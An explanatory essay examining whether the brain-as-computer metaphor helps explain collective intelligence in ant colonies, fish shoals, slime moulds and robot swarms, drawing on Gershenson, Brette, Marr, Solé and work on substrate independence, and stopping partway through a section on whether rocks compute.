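# Is the brain-as-computer metaphor a useful basis for studying collective intelligence in swarms and other systems without neurons?

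## What the brain-as-computer metaphor says and what it is asked to do

The brain-as-computer metaphor describes brains in computer terms such as program, code, memory and processing. In its modern form it goes back to the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated neurons, which either fire or stay silent, as logic gates. Researchers who study animal groups have since compared those groups to brains. For example, a swarm of honeybees settles on one new home although no bee directs the others, and many biologists see this as similar to what neurons do in a brain. Together, the two comparisons link computers to brains, and brains to systems whose interacting units are not neurons.

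The red wood ants of European forests are a good test case for the chain. They feed on the excretions of aphids high in the trees, and a colony uses the same trails to the same trees year after year, although no single ant knows the whole trail system. In *Your brain has more in common with an ant colony* (2019), an essay on the World Economic Forum's site, the biologist Deborah Gordon explains that each ant tends to keep to one trail. The colony spends the winter huddled under the snow, and in spring, as the Finnish ant specialist Rainer Rosengren showed, an older ant goes out along its usual trail with a young one. The older ant dies and the young one keeps using the trail, so the trail system lasts longer than the ants that made it.

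Gordon remarks that likening brains to computers, and computers to brains, has led people to think of memory as something like information on a hard drive. A wood ant colony has no such record, only old ants that walk with young ones. A biologist who looks for a stored record will not find it, but rejecting the word "memory" altogether may mean overlooking that the colony does reproduce last year's behaviour. The practical question is whether the computer comparison helps anyone understand or build collective intelligence, or whether researchers would do better to say only that ants, neurons and transistors all process information.

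### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who use the metaphor may be claiming that brains are computers, that swarms are like brains, or that brains and swarms both process information. They often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for the others.

That brains are computers is a claim about one organ. It has no bearing on ants until someone adds a further premise.

The claim that swarms are like brains is about groups. A swarm is a group of moving units that act together through local interactions and without a central controller. A colony is a group of social insects that lives and reproduces as a unit. In an interview for Stanford's *Where ant colonies keep their brains*, Gordon makes the claim specific by comparing an ant deciding whether to leave the nest with a neuron "deciding" whether to fire. The ant responds to the rate at which it meets other ants, much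 as the neuron responds to the rate at which other neurons stimulate it. Biologists can measure both rates, so her comparison has the merit of being testable.

The claim that both process information is much weaker. Information processing here means any lawful change of states that carry information about something, whatever the states are made of. *On Having No Head* (2016), a survey of cognition across biology, collects reports of decision-making and memory in sperm, amoebae, yeast and plants, and concludes that such functions are not exclusive to neural networks. In *Intelligence as Information Processing* (2021), Gershenson prefers to describe swarms this way and thinks the computer metaphor does not suit them. Critics worry that the description is too broad. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) treats cognition as a matter of degree, but reports the opposing view that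 a definition loose enough to include every responsive system makes the word "cognition" trivial.

McCulloch and Pitts likened neurons to logic gates because neurons fire all or nothing. Gordon likens ants to neurons because both respond to rates of contact. Even if both comparisons are sound, it does not follow that an ant colony resembles a computer in any important way. To establish that, someone has to show that brains share the same feature with both computers and colonies.

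### Two senses of "computer"

Much of the dispute over whether the brain is a computer is about what "computer" means. Richards and Lillicrap argued in 2022 that the two sides use different definitions. *The brain-computer analogy* (2023), a review of twelve articles on the comparison, describes the distinction they drew.

A computer, in the everyday sense, is a human-made device, such as a laptop, that processes inputs in sequence and produces outputs. Brains are not computers in this sense, nor do they closely resemble them. Enormous numbers of neurons work in parallel, brains do not store memories at numbered addresses, and a brain controls a body whose movements change what the brain senses next.

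The formal sense comes from mathematics and is based on the Turing machine, an imaginary device that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a finite table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. A function is computable if some Turing machine can work out its values. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if the other machine's rules are written on its tape.

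For Richards and Lillicrap, a computer in the formal sense is physical machinery that can in theory compute *any* computable function. If computing just one such function were enough, a thrown ball would be a computer, because it traces a parabola, which is a computable function. The machinery need not be made of silicon or operate step by step, and it may work quite unlike a Turing machine as long as it can compute the same functions. Brains seem to qualify on two grounds. A person can carry out any program by hand, given enough time and paper. And artificial neural networks can in principle compute any computable function, so real neurons, which are presumably no less capable, should be able to as well. By this definition, "the brain is a computer" is literally true, and the interesting question is what kind of computer it is.

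Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, thinks this leaves out the defining feature of a computer, which is that someone can program it. A program is a set of explicit instructions that specify in advance what the system will do. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield believed that a mind separate from the brain programmed it, but most neuroscientists do not believe in such a mind. Brette argues that "program" becomes a metaphor if they say instead that evolution programs the brain, because natural selection works on random changes and involves no explicit instructions. Brette makes the same argument about the claim that the brain programs itself when it learns, because a cat cannot program itself to play chess, however plastic its brain.

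The formal definition appears to avoid this objection because it refers only to what the machinery could compute, not to programmers. Brette responds by questioning the word "could". Given an endless pile of electronic components, someone could assemble a circuit to compute any computable function, yet nobody would call the pile a computer. It would become one only if it also had a mechanism that built the right circuit on instruction. In his view, the same applies to neurons, so the fact that a suitable network of them could compute anything does not show that a brain can.

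This seems right as a reply to the argument from neural networks. It is weaker against the argument from pencil and paper, because a person does follow instructions. Brette grants that an educated person may be a computer in this "trivial" sense, but denies that cats and young children are. His concession is little help with ants, because nobody can give a wood ant colony a list of instructions to work through. Anyone who wants to call the colony a computer in the formal sense has to appeal to what ants could do under some suitable arrangement, and the pile of components is a real difficulty for that appeal. Robot swarms are different because engineers write their programs, so each robot is a computer in both Brette's sense and the everyday one.

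### Problem, algorithm and material

Brette has a similar complaint about the word "algorithm". An algorithm breaks a task down into a finite set of elementary operations in a certain order. Planets move according to laws, and an astronomer can simulate their motion with an algorithm, but the solar system does not run one. Likewise, the standard equations for a neuron's electrical activity, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, describe how voltages and currents constrain one another. A computer solves these equations in a series of steps, but the neuron's membrane does not carry out those steps.

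How much this matters depends on what kind of description a researcher wants. The neuroscientist David Marr, in his book *Vision* (1982), separated three levels of explanation for a system that processes information. The top level is the problem the system has to solve and why it has to solve it. The middle level is the algorithm, meaning the procedure and the form in which the system represents its inputs and outputs. The bottom level is the physical implementation. For the wood ants, the problem is how to get back each spring to trees that still have aphids. The procedure, if it can be called one, is for young ants to follow old ones and keep to the trail they learn. The implementation is the ants themselves, with their legs, sense of smell and short lives.

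Marr's levels can be used to specify how a colony and a brain are alike. They may solve the same problem by different procedures, or they may share a procedure but differ completely in their physical makeup. Only the second possibility matters for substrate independence, the claim that a capacity depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of.

But the levels are easy to separate in a computer because engineers designed it that way, and they may not be separable in a living system. *The brain-computer analogy* summarises the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta's case against assuming that they are. The parts that hold a computer together are distinct from the parts that process information, but it is far from clear that this is true of a brain, where details that seem only to provide physical support may affect thought. The same problem is easy to see in the wood ants. The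 death of old foragers seems to be a fact about the colony's material, yet the colony has a procedure for handing trails on to the young only because foragers die.

### From the colony as a body to the colony as a brain

Biologists compared colonies with single living things long before electronic computers existed. The zoologist William Morton Wheeler wrote *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911) as a lecture for the marine laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, and he meant the title literally. He argued that a colony behaves as a unit, resists fusion with other colonies and defends itself as a whole. Its queen and its winged males and females correspond to an animal's reproductive cells, and its sterile workers and soldiers to the rest of the body. He thought the whole colony, seen in action, would look like a gigantic single-celled creature, with the nest for a shell, the queen for a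 nucleus and the files of workers for the extensions it puts out to feed. Such a creature has no brain, and Wheeler was interested in how a colony feeds, breeds and protects itself. He said that treating the colony as an organism had repeatedly been useful in his own research.

By 1979, when Douglas Hofstadter published *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the comparison had moved to the brain. In the book's dialogue *Ant Fugue*, an anteater enjoys witty conversation with Aunt Hillary, an ant colony whose ants are all stupid. Achilles cannot see where the wit comes from, and the Tortoise replies that nobody thinks single brain cells must be intelligent for a person to talk intelligently. The argument is sound but limited. It shows that stupid parts do not rule out a clever whole, but it gives no reason to think that any real colony is clever. Real ants are also not stupid. *The 2025 motile active matter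 roadmap*, a survey of research on self-moving matter, points out that individual ants, fish and birds have considerable cognitive abilities, which models of swarms tend to leave out.

Neurons also have stable, identifiable partners, while the links in an animal group are, in the roadmap's words, temporary, anonymous and noisy. In *Liquid brains, solid brains*, Solé, Moses and Forrest (2019) used this contrast to classify networks. The units of a solid brain keep fixed places and lasting connections, while those of a liquid brain move about and meet only briefly. Ant and termite colonies are liquid, as are immune systems, whose cells travel through the body. In *How does mobility help distributed systems compute?*, Vining, Esponda and colleagues (2019) class plants, microprocessors and the human brain as solid. They suggest that stable connections suit a system to processing images and symbols,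 while moving units can cover a large and changeable space, as when ants defend a territory against attack from several directions.

Slime moulds are harder to place in this scheme. *Physarum polycephalum*, the most studied species, is a single giant cell that spreads over its surroundings as a network of tubes. Unlike an ant colony, whose members each have a brain, it has no neurons. Solé, Moses and Forrest count some slime moulds as liquid, but *Physarum* seems to lie between the two types. Its tubes are physical connections, though it keeps regrowing them.

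For this classification, Vining and colleagues define a brain unusually broadly, as "a collection of agents that act in concert to process information". By that definition, an ant colony is a brain, and so is the chip in a laptop. This is harmless for sorting systems, and the classification raises good questions about what movement does for a group. But it makes "swarms are like brains" true by definition, so the phrase "liquid brain" is not evidence that colonies and nervous systems work alike.

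### How to tell whether the metaphor is useful

Gershenson proposes judging metaphors by whether they help people understand phenomena or build systems, and accepts that different metaphors may suit different purposes. This standard is sensible but loose, because almost any comparison can leave somebody feeling that they understand. *The brain-computer analogy* describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogy, which helps make the standard more precise. Hesse calls the properties that two things share their positive analogy, and the properties they don't share their negative analogy. Properties not yet known to belong to either group make up the neutral analogy.

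The neutral part of a comparison can make it useful to science, and the test is whether the metaphor yields predictions that experiments then confirm. Redescribing a known fact does not count. Calling the wood ants' trails a memory adds nothing unless it leads someone to expect a result they would not otherwise have looked for, such as a particular way in which the trails fade or fail. If a model of neurons correctly predicts what a colony will do, that supports the claim that swarms are like brains. It supports the claim that brains are computers only if the model depended on some idea from computing.

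Another test, which concerns the negative analogy, is whether the metaphor hides differences that matter. Brette quotes George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who wrote that what metaphor does is "limit what we notice". Every comparison leaves something out, and an omission is a fault only when it sends researchers after the wrong thing, as the picture of a hard drive might with the wood ants, or leads them to expect of a colony what only fixed wiring or fast signals make possible.

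The last test is whether the metaphor helps people build working systems, such as groups of robots that search an area or agree on a choice without a leader. The metaphor could pass this test without being true, because an engineer may get a good design from a mistaken idea of how ants behave. The robots' success also would not show that ants work the same way, since the robots run programs that somebody wrote.

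## Describing intelligence as information processing

Researchers define intelligence in many ways and haven't agreed on a definition, so the meaning of the word can't settle whether a swarm is intelligent. Gershenson starts from this difficulty in *Intelligence as Information Processing*, and points out that scientists also study life and complexity without agreed definitions. He borrows an idea from Mario Lagunez, who generalised Alan Turing's test of whether a machine is intelligent. In Lagunez's version, an observer judges by some criterion whether a system's action was intelligent. The same action can pass by one criterion and fail by another, so no behaviour is intelligent in itself.

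Gershenson then proposes comparing systems by their organisation rather than by what they are made of, with information as the common measure. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information by how much a receiver learns from each new symbol in a message. A string that repeats one symbol carries none, because the receiver already knows what is coming, while a series of coin tosses carries as much as possible. Shannon's measure leaves out meaning, which for Gershenson lies in how an agent uses the information. His example is a simple robot, imagined by Valentino Braitenberg, whose sensors drive its wheels so that it steers towards light. If microphones replace the light sensors, the same wiring processes information with a quite different meaning.

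Gershenson defines an agent as intelligent if it transforms information, either its own or its environment's, to increase its "satisfaction" (σ). Satisfaction is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the agent has achieved its goals, and it doesn't imply a feeling of contentment. An observer decides what the goals are, where the agent ends and its environment begins, and at what scale to look, so the agent may be one ant or a whole colony.

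### Working out σ for a colony without a nest

Suppose a colony of 200 ants has lost its nest and there are two cavities nearby. An observer rates one cavity at 0.9 and the other at 0.6, and takes the colony's goal to be living together in a good home. In *The Sigma Profile*, Gershenson (2008) measured the satisfaction of a simulated group by the share of its members in the largest cluster. The observer can adapt that measure by defining the colony's satisfaction, σ, as the share of ants in the largest housed group multiplied by the rating of their cavity. Then σ is 0 while all the ants are in the open, 0.9 if they all move into the better cavity, and 0.6 if they all move into the worse one. If 110 choose the better cavity and 90 the worse, σ is 0.55 × 0.9, or about 0.5.

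*The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) describes how real ant colonies choose a nest. A scout that finds a promising cavity goes back and recruits other ants, and recruits harder the better the cavity seems. The recruits inspect the cavity themselves and recruit in turn. Once the number of ants in one cavity reaches a quorum, the ants there start to carry the rest of the colony in. The ants convert information about the cavities from inspections into rates of recruitment, and then into a head count, and σ rises as a result. The colony is therefore intelligent by Gershenson's definition, and this description of how it decides does not rely on brains or computers.

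Another observer might care only about how well housed the average ant is. The divided colony's average rating is 0.765, higher than the 0.6 of a colony united in the worse cavity, so the two observers rank the same outcomes in opposite orders. A biologist who knows that small fragments of a colony die out will prefer the formula that gives a higher score to colonies that stay together, but that knowledge comes from studying ants, not from the definition of σ.

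Gershenson also uses σ to describe conflict. He defines the friction between two agents as φ = −(Δσ₁ + Δσ₂)/2, where Δσ is the change in each agent's satisfaction. If a worker loses 0.1 by carrying a nestmate that gains 0.5, the friction is −0.2, and the negative value means a net gain. In his 2008 simulation, agents wandered in search of food, and those in a cluster used less energy. As he increased this saving, the largest cluster contained a larger share of the agents and the population grew, but the average agent held less energy. The group's satisfaction rose while its members' average satisfaction fell, which a single score for the whole system would not have shown.

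The method has had some success in engineering. *Self-organizing urban transportation systems* (2009) reports that it helped in designing self-organising traffic lights, with stopped cars treated as a sign of friction. A traffic engineer can legitimately choose the goal because the lights exist to serve it. The definition is harder to apply to ants, since their goal is not the biologist's to choose.

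### Thermostats, stones and the choice of observer

A thermostat seems to qualify as intelligent. Suppose its target is 20 °C, and σ is 1 at the target and falls steadily to 0 at either 0 °C or 40 °C. In a room at 15 °C, σ is 0.75. The thermostat converts the temperature into a signal that turns on the heating, and σ rises to 1. Gershenson would probably accept this, since he wrote in 2008 that "any phenomenon can be described as an agent" and gave an electron the goal of reaching its lowest energy. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that an observer can credit even a broken thermostat, stuck on one output, with the goal of producing that output, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill.

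A definition of intelligence that includes rocks is no help in studying swarms. This one can exclude them if observers read "transforms information to increase σ" as requiring that σ would be lower if the information were missing or wrong. A working thermostat meets this requirement, because cutting the wire to its sensor leaves the room too hot or too cold. A rock has no such wire, and cutting the broken thermostat's wire does not lower σ. Working thermostats still count as very slightly intelligent on this reading, which seems tolerable if intelligence is a matter of degree.

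Even so, σ measures success, which depends partly on luck. A colony in a forest with only poor cavities will score badly however well its scouts search. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, describe a similar case, in which a mouse looks for cheese in a maze that has none and an observer cannot tell its search from aimless wandering. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) avoids rewarding luck by measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour. By that measure, a system that reliably does the worst thing for a goal is as goal-directed as one that reliably does the best, even though the first system's σ would be close to 0.

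The observer's role is a more serious worry, because it may seem to make intelligence subjective. Abel and colleagues argue that anyone who calls a system an agent has already made four arbitrary choices: where its boundary lies, which variables could count as causes of its actions, what counts as genuinely pursuing a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Rajcic and Søgaard add that goals can be described in ever finer detail. A mouse may be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger, and its behaviour in one maze will fit all three. They conclude that measuring goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

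Once an observer has chosen the terms of a description, evidence can show how well it fits. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, developed a way to test this. They describe a system either as a device, using a rule that gives an output for each input, or as an agent, using a goal and the assumption that the system mostly acts to achieve it. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground, since the wish does not explain why its path is a parabola. For a program that plays Go, the mechanical description is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts well. They place the thermostat on the "knife edge" because its two descriptions are about equally simple.

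To turn this into a calculation, they gave both kinds of description a prior probability of one half and applied Bayes' rule. If G is the probability that the agent descriptions together give to the observed behaviour, and D the probability that the device descriptions give to it, the probability that the system is an agent is G/(G + D). They tested this on a triangle moving on a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had the triangle heading for one of the balloons, while the device descriptions had it choosing each move from a table with 24 entries, according to its last move and what lay in front of it. Some paths were classified as agent-like and others as device-like. Another observer could start from different priors, but for anyone who accepts these priors, the calculation determines how each path is classified.

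An ant colony moving house is presumably closer to the Go program than to the thermostat. The description "it moves into the best cavity within reach" is usually right, and it is much shorter than a table of what the colony does for every possible arrangement of cavities. Biology also narrows the observer's choices. Gershenson suggests that goals such as survival reduce to an agent propagating its own information, and notes that in social insects selection acts on whole colonies. A biologist therefore has grounds to draw the boundary around the colony and to count survival and reproduction among its goals. There are no such grounds for a flock of birds that forms in the morning and breaks up at night, so claims about its σ depend much more on the observer.

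### Whether the computer metaphor suits swarms

Gershenson uses a formalism called computing networks to argue that what a system is made of need not affect, in theory, what it can do. But in practice, he says, swarms process far less information than brains, because neurons interact within milliseconds while insects take seconds and reach only their neighbours. He concludes that "the brain as computer metaphor is not appropriate" for studying swarms, or collective intelligence in general.

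Slow, local contact between members of a colony is no reason to think that ideas from computing, such as memory or parallel search, describe the colony badly. The formal definition of a computer sets no minimum speed and does not require every part to reach every other part. The room-sized machines of the 1950s were computers, though they were vastly slower than a modern phone. Slow, local contact does limit what a colony can work out in a given time, so nobody should expect brain-like performance from it.

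Elsewhere in the paper, Gershenson gives an argument that might have supported his case better. A universal Turing machine takes in nothing new after it starts and gives its answer only when it stops, whereas minds, like colonies, keep taking in information and do not stop. But he also notes that many working computers do not stop either, and that an operating system waits for events and responds to them. The argument therefore counts against one mathematical model of computing, and against applying that model to brains as much as to swarms.

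Gershenson helps explain his verdict when he remarks in his conclusion that the metaphor's limits lie more with "brain" than with "computer". Plants, bacterial colonies and swarms all behave intelligently by his definition, and a researcher who takes the brain as the model of intelligence may miss how they do it. "Computer" is less of a problem because he is willing to use the word for any machine that processes information. In that broad sense, though, a swarm is a computer too, so his own account of swarms keeps the computer half of the metaphor under another name. He is really rejecting the use of one organ as the standard for all intelligence, and his case for that is stronger.

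His account also leads to a prediction that the brain metaphor does not. Processing a lot of information takes a lot of resources, so animals that can leave some of it to their group or their surroundings may evolve to do less of it themselves. If so, members of highly collective species should often be worse at a task on their own than members of related, more solitary species.

Gershenson's 2021 account of AI is now out of date. He wrote that programmers fix in advance what information means to a program, as when they train one to recognise cats, and that the search for more general artificial intelligence had produced little except speculation. Large language models have since become capable of what Solé and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on cognition spaces, call "sustained, abstract, and flexible interaction". General-purpose models now write software and prove open conjectures in mathematics.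 Gershenson's definition of intelligence did not depend on these claims, and it covers the newer systems because it applies regardless of what a system is made of.

### What a group has that one animal lacks

The claim that a colony processes information doesn't specify which information the colony has or what it can do with it. Pilgrim and colleagues try to specify both by asking how a group's resources differ from those of one animal. They draw partly on models of computers, including the Turing machine, and partly on models of human thought to list four kinds of resource, ranging from inputs to outputs.

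| Resource | One animal | A group |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory information | What it senses (I) | Everything its members sense (ΣI) |
| States | Its memory, location and bodily condition (S) | Every combination of its members' states, together with the group's own structure (S꜀ × ΠS) |
| Processes | What goes on inside it (F) | What goes on inside each member, plus the interactions between them (F꜀ + ΣF) |
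| Actions | What it can do (A) | Every combination of what its members can do (ΠA) |

The symbol Σ stands for a total and Π for all possible combinations. Ten pigeons have at most ten times the sensory information of one pigeon, and less if they all see the same things. But if each pigeon can fly in any of four directions, the ten together have 4¹⁰, or just over a million, possible joint actions. Most of these are useless to a flock trying to get home, but such a large number leaves much room for strategies that no single bird could carry out, such as hunting in complementary roles or keeping watch in turns.

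Some familiar advantages of groups follow from this description. If animals make independent errors in judging a direction, the variance of their average judgement is inversely proportional to their number, so the average of four birds' judgements typically has half the error of one bird's. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the birds share, so Krause (2026), in *Collective Intelligence*, requires that the members of a group collect information at least partly independently. Groups also gain in memory, because members can copy information from one another and the information can outlast any of them, as it does on the wood ants' trails.

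Groups also have disadvantages. One pigeon cannot use another's memory directly and must rely on signals, which take time and energy and carry limited information. The members may also have conflicting interests. In groups that share the work of watching for predators, each animal may be tempted to leave the watching to others, and selfish groups detect fewer predators than cooperative ones. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that some mechanisms avoid this problem. A pigeon that flies with the flock influences its direction whether it means to or not, so it cannot benefit without contributing.

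### How a shoal finds the dark

The clearest case in their paper is the golden shiner, a small schooling fish that prefers the dark. Princeton University's *The effective collective* (2013) describes the original experiment, by Andrew Berdahl, Iain Couzin and colleagues. They put between one and 256 shiners in a tank and projected a moving field of light onto it, bright at the edges and dark in the centre, with small dark patches that wandered at random. Single fish swam faster where the light was brighter, but did not reliably turn towards the dark. Large shoals followed the dark region as it moved, and their ability to follow it rose sharply once they covered a large enough area.

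The shoal can turn towards darker water without any fish needing to know which way the light fades. When one side of the shoal enters a darker area, the fish there slow down while those on the bright side keep up their pace. Attraction to their neighbours pulls the faster fish round towards the slower ones, much as a row of people with linked arms swings round when those at one end slow down. The slower fish also bunch up, which attracts still more fish.

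Pilgrim and colleagues analyse this with Marr's three levels, but work up from the lowest, the physical resources. Each fish senses only the light where it is, but together the fish sample the light at many points. Pilgrim and colleagues call this spread of samples a representation of the gradient, the direction and rate at which the light changes. The differences in speed and the attraction between neighbours then turn the samples into a change of course. National Geographic's *the real wisdom of the crowds* (2013) makes the bolder claim that "by moving as one, they can compute as one."

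Brette's objection about the solar system applies here, since no fish reads the samples and a physicist could describe the shoal entirely by its forces and speeds. The information-processing description is useful if it adds something to the physical one, and here it does so by drawing attention to the shoal's width. A shoal can compare light levels only across the distance it covers, so a very compact one should do badly even if it has many members. The comparison with a brain would not suggest this, because neurons do not spread out across the scene to sample it.

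A later experiment shows why researchers need to examine the mechanism as well as the result. Puckett, Pokhrel and Giannini (2018), in *Collective gradient sensing in fish schools*, compared golden shiners with rummy-nose tetras in a tank with a moving dark spot. They ran five trials for each species in schools of 16, 32, 64 and 128. The tetras did better than the shiners at every size. The shiners' changes of speed and direction followed their neighbours' positions, while the tetras' followed the light gradient itself. Tetras can sense the gradient individually, so an observer who saw only that their schools found the dark might wrongly credit them with the shiners' collective method.

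Puckett and colleagues' basic score, the average darkness around the fish, is in effect a σ for the school. They then divided it by the score the fish would have had on the same paths if the light had stayed at its average over time. σ does not require this step, which keeps fish from scoring well merely by staying in a part of the tank that is usually dark. The result is close to the stricter reading of Gershenson's definition, because it measures what the fish gained by responding to changing information.

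The results of the two experiments conflict on one point, because Puckett and colleagues found no effect of group size on the shiners' performance. They suggest that big schools of their fish, which were slightly larger than Berdahl's, did not fit in the dark spot and so lost the advantage of numbers. This is plausible, and their largest schools did perform close to the best possible for schools of that size. They also tested no group smaller than 16, so their results provide little evidence about the sudden improvement that Berdahl and his colleagues saw as groups grew.

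Pilgrim and colleagues draw further predictions from their scheme. A colony with some scouts backing one cavity and some another could hold the thought "this one or that one", although each scout backs only one. An experimenter might test this by destroying the leading cavity halfway through the decision and seeing whether a divided colony recovers faster than a united one. They also predict that groups will decide quickly when their members agree and slow down when they disagree, much as people switch from intuition to deliberation. These are good predictions, but they draw heavily on the psychology of individual minds, and someone who thought of colonies as brains might also have made them.

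Their predictions about conflict and shared error are more distinctive. Neurons in one body gain little by shirking, so the brain metaphor gives no reason to look for free-riders in a flock. The resource scheme does, and it implies that groups should need fewer ways of enforcing cooperation when the act of taking part itself benefits each member.

### Maps of possible cognition

Solé and colleagues focus more on comparing all cognitive systems than on how one group works. Biologists sometimes plot organisms in a "morphospace", a diagram whose axes are properties of form, to see which combinations exist and which do not. *Cognition spaces* plots cognitive systems in the same way, using three diagrams with three axes each.

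One diagram compares systems without neurons to a few simple neural ones. Its axes are spatial complexity, computational complexity and the part that development plays in producing the system. It includes bacteria, slime moulds, the immune system, organoids (small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs) and xenobots (which researchers build from living cells). The slime mould *Physarum* appears both alone and as part of a hybrid. When it finds a short path through a maze, Solé and colleagues credit both the mould and the maze, because the experimenter's walls restrict where the mould can grow.

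Most swarms belong on another diagram, which has axes for agency, computational complexity and the complexity of interactions between agents. In ant colonies, simple individuals interact densely and rely heavily on marks and structures in their surroundings. Birds in flocks and fish in schools interact just as intensely but in real time, so their patterns vanish when the interaction stops. Honeybee colonies rank higher on agency because individual bees learn and remember more. Robots and computer programs cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low.

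The remaining diagram places human-AI pairs by the complexity of the AI, the depth of the exchange and how much control the person keeps, although its caption lists the complexity of human cognition instead of control. The diagram has little bearing on swarms, but the inconsistency shows that its axes are rough.

The agency axis has a more exact definition. Let V measure how far a system is from breaking down permanently, for example by starving. Let π be the system's policy, the probability of each action in each situation, and let J(π) be the total V the system can expect over some period under that policy. Agency is then |∂J/∂π|, the amount by which J changes when the policy changes slightly. A colony that stops looking for food will die, so its agency is high. An ordinary thermostat will last about as long whether or not it heats the room, so its agency is close to zero.

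This definition handles the thermostat better than σ does, because it ties the goal to the system's own survival and leaves less for the observer to choose. It also explains why Solé and colleagues see a gap between living and artificial systems. Engineers set a robot's objectives and can pause, copy or restart it without loss to it. The definition implies that better algorithms alone will not close the gap, and that robots would gain agency if they had to find their own energy and could not be restarted. The brain metaphor has neither implication, because it compares how systems process information and leaves out whether they have anything to lose.

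Solé and colleagues attach most importance to the large empty regions in their diagrams. A region might be empty because physics rules out such systems, because evolution happened not to reach them, or because engineers have not yet tried to build them. For systems without neurons, they favour the last two explanations and expect hybrids of living and engineered parts to fill some of the space. They cite mixed groups of insects and robots, which reach joint decisions the same way insects alone do.

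However, a claim that something will eventually turn up in an empty region is hard to refute. The paper also describes the first diagram as non-metric, meaning it shows the order of systems along an axis but not the distances between them, so the size of a gap depends on how the diagram was drawn. Until someone measures the axes, the diagrams are more useful for suggesting systems to build than for explaining why nobody has built them.

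### Degrees or a threshold

Gershenson, like Solé and colleagues, treats cognition as a matter of degree. The rival view is that cognition begins at a threshold, such as having a nervous system or using internal representations. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims, 2025) collects arguments from sceptics who want to keep the term "cognition" narrow. Adams holds that cognition requires mental states that represent things in a particular way, and that bacteria lack such states. Loy and colleagues see no conclusive evidence that "learning" in organisms without neurons resembles what psychologists study under that name. Figdor warns that the same mathematical model of feedback may fit a bacterium and an animal while leaving out how their behaviours are related.

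Figdor's warning matters most for swarms, because much of the case for likening them to brains is that the same models describe both. A model that fits both well shows that they change in the same way over time, but any other similarity needs further evidence.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims reply that biologists do not need to agree on a definition before they start. Embryologists never settled what "development" means, yet comparing how different animals develop proved very productive. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims also quote the biologist Ernst Mayr, who called the search for shared genes in distantly related species "quite futile". Researchers later found the same body-patterning genes across much of the animal kingdom. This is a fair answer to anyone who would forbid the research, but it does not show that the research will find cognition in slime moulds. Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims share the worry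 that a very loose definition would make the word trivial.

In *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, Nejad Kourki (2025) shares that concern and looks for thresholds along the scale. He draws on work by Barron, Halina and Klein, who identify five major changes in the evolution of animal cognition: networks of neurons, centralised nervous systems, recurrent connections, layered structures and reflection. He adds an earlier stage, in which unspecialised cells coordinate without neurons. He also suggests keeping the word "cognition" for coordination that is fairly fast and reversible, which would exclude slow processes such as growth.

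*Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, a 2026 review of the debate about plant intelligence, also treats cognition as a matter of degree but sets a minimum. According to the review, a candidate for minimal cognition must not only be adaptive but also regulate itself flexibly as a whole, and its past states or acquired information must change how it responds later. A simple thermostat fails this test because it always responds to the same temperature in the same way.

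These two proposals classify collective behaviour differently. A colony's search for a nest meets Nejad Kourki's condition because it is fast and the ants can abandon a cavity until they reach a quorum. The wood ants' trails pass from one generation of workers to the next over years, so they probably do not meet it. If a colony counts as an organism, as Wheeler thought, the trails are the stronger candidate by the plant review's standard, because last year's experience changes where the colony feeds this year. A shoal of shiners moves towards the dark quickly and reversibly, but the fish follow a rule that depends only on the current light and their current neighbours.

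## Arguments over whether the material matters

Gershenson defines intelligence without mentioning what a system is made of, and Solé and colleagues plot living and artificial systems on the same diagrams. Both assume that a description can leave out the material and still capture what matters. Philosophers have argued about this assumption since the 1960s. If it is right, findings about neurons may also hold for ants, and engineers can hope to get the same behaviour from robots. Otherwise, a brain and a colony may look alike only because the description omits whatever makes them different.

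### One function in several materials

Functionalists hold that a state counts as a pain or a belief because of what causes it, what it causes and how it interacts with other states. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state follows injury and makes an animal protect the injured part. Hilary Putnam developed functionalism in the 1960s, arguing against philosophers who identified pain with one kind of brain state. He pointed out that an octopus can presumably feel pain, although its brain is very different from a mammal's. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisation" for cases where different physical arrangements perform the same function.

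A function can be realised in many materials and still not work in every material. Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, explains this with mousetraps. A trap may use a spring or glue, but it has to hold a real mouse, so some materials won't do. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini calls a process medium-independent only if all it needs from the material is enough distinct states, related in the right way. Morse code is an example, because a message can consist of flashes, sounds or pencil marks as long as the receiver can tell short from long. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters* (2026) points out that digestion is not medium-independent. Piccinini holds that all computation is medium-independent.

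Only some of what an ant colony does when it moves to a new nest is substrate-independent. The scouts' rule, "start carrying once enough ants are here", depends only on a number, so people in a room or robots exchanging messages could follow it equally well. Carrying the larvae, however, takes jaws or something else that can grip them. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a colony as a whole is substrate-independent, and biologists have to ask about each function separately.

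### Whether a rock computes

If only the pattern matters, too many objects may count as having it. Putnam later turned against functionalism, and in *Representation and Reality* (1988) he argued that any ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle similarly claimed that, under some description of its molecules, the wall behind him was running a word processor.

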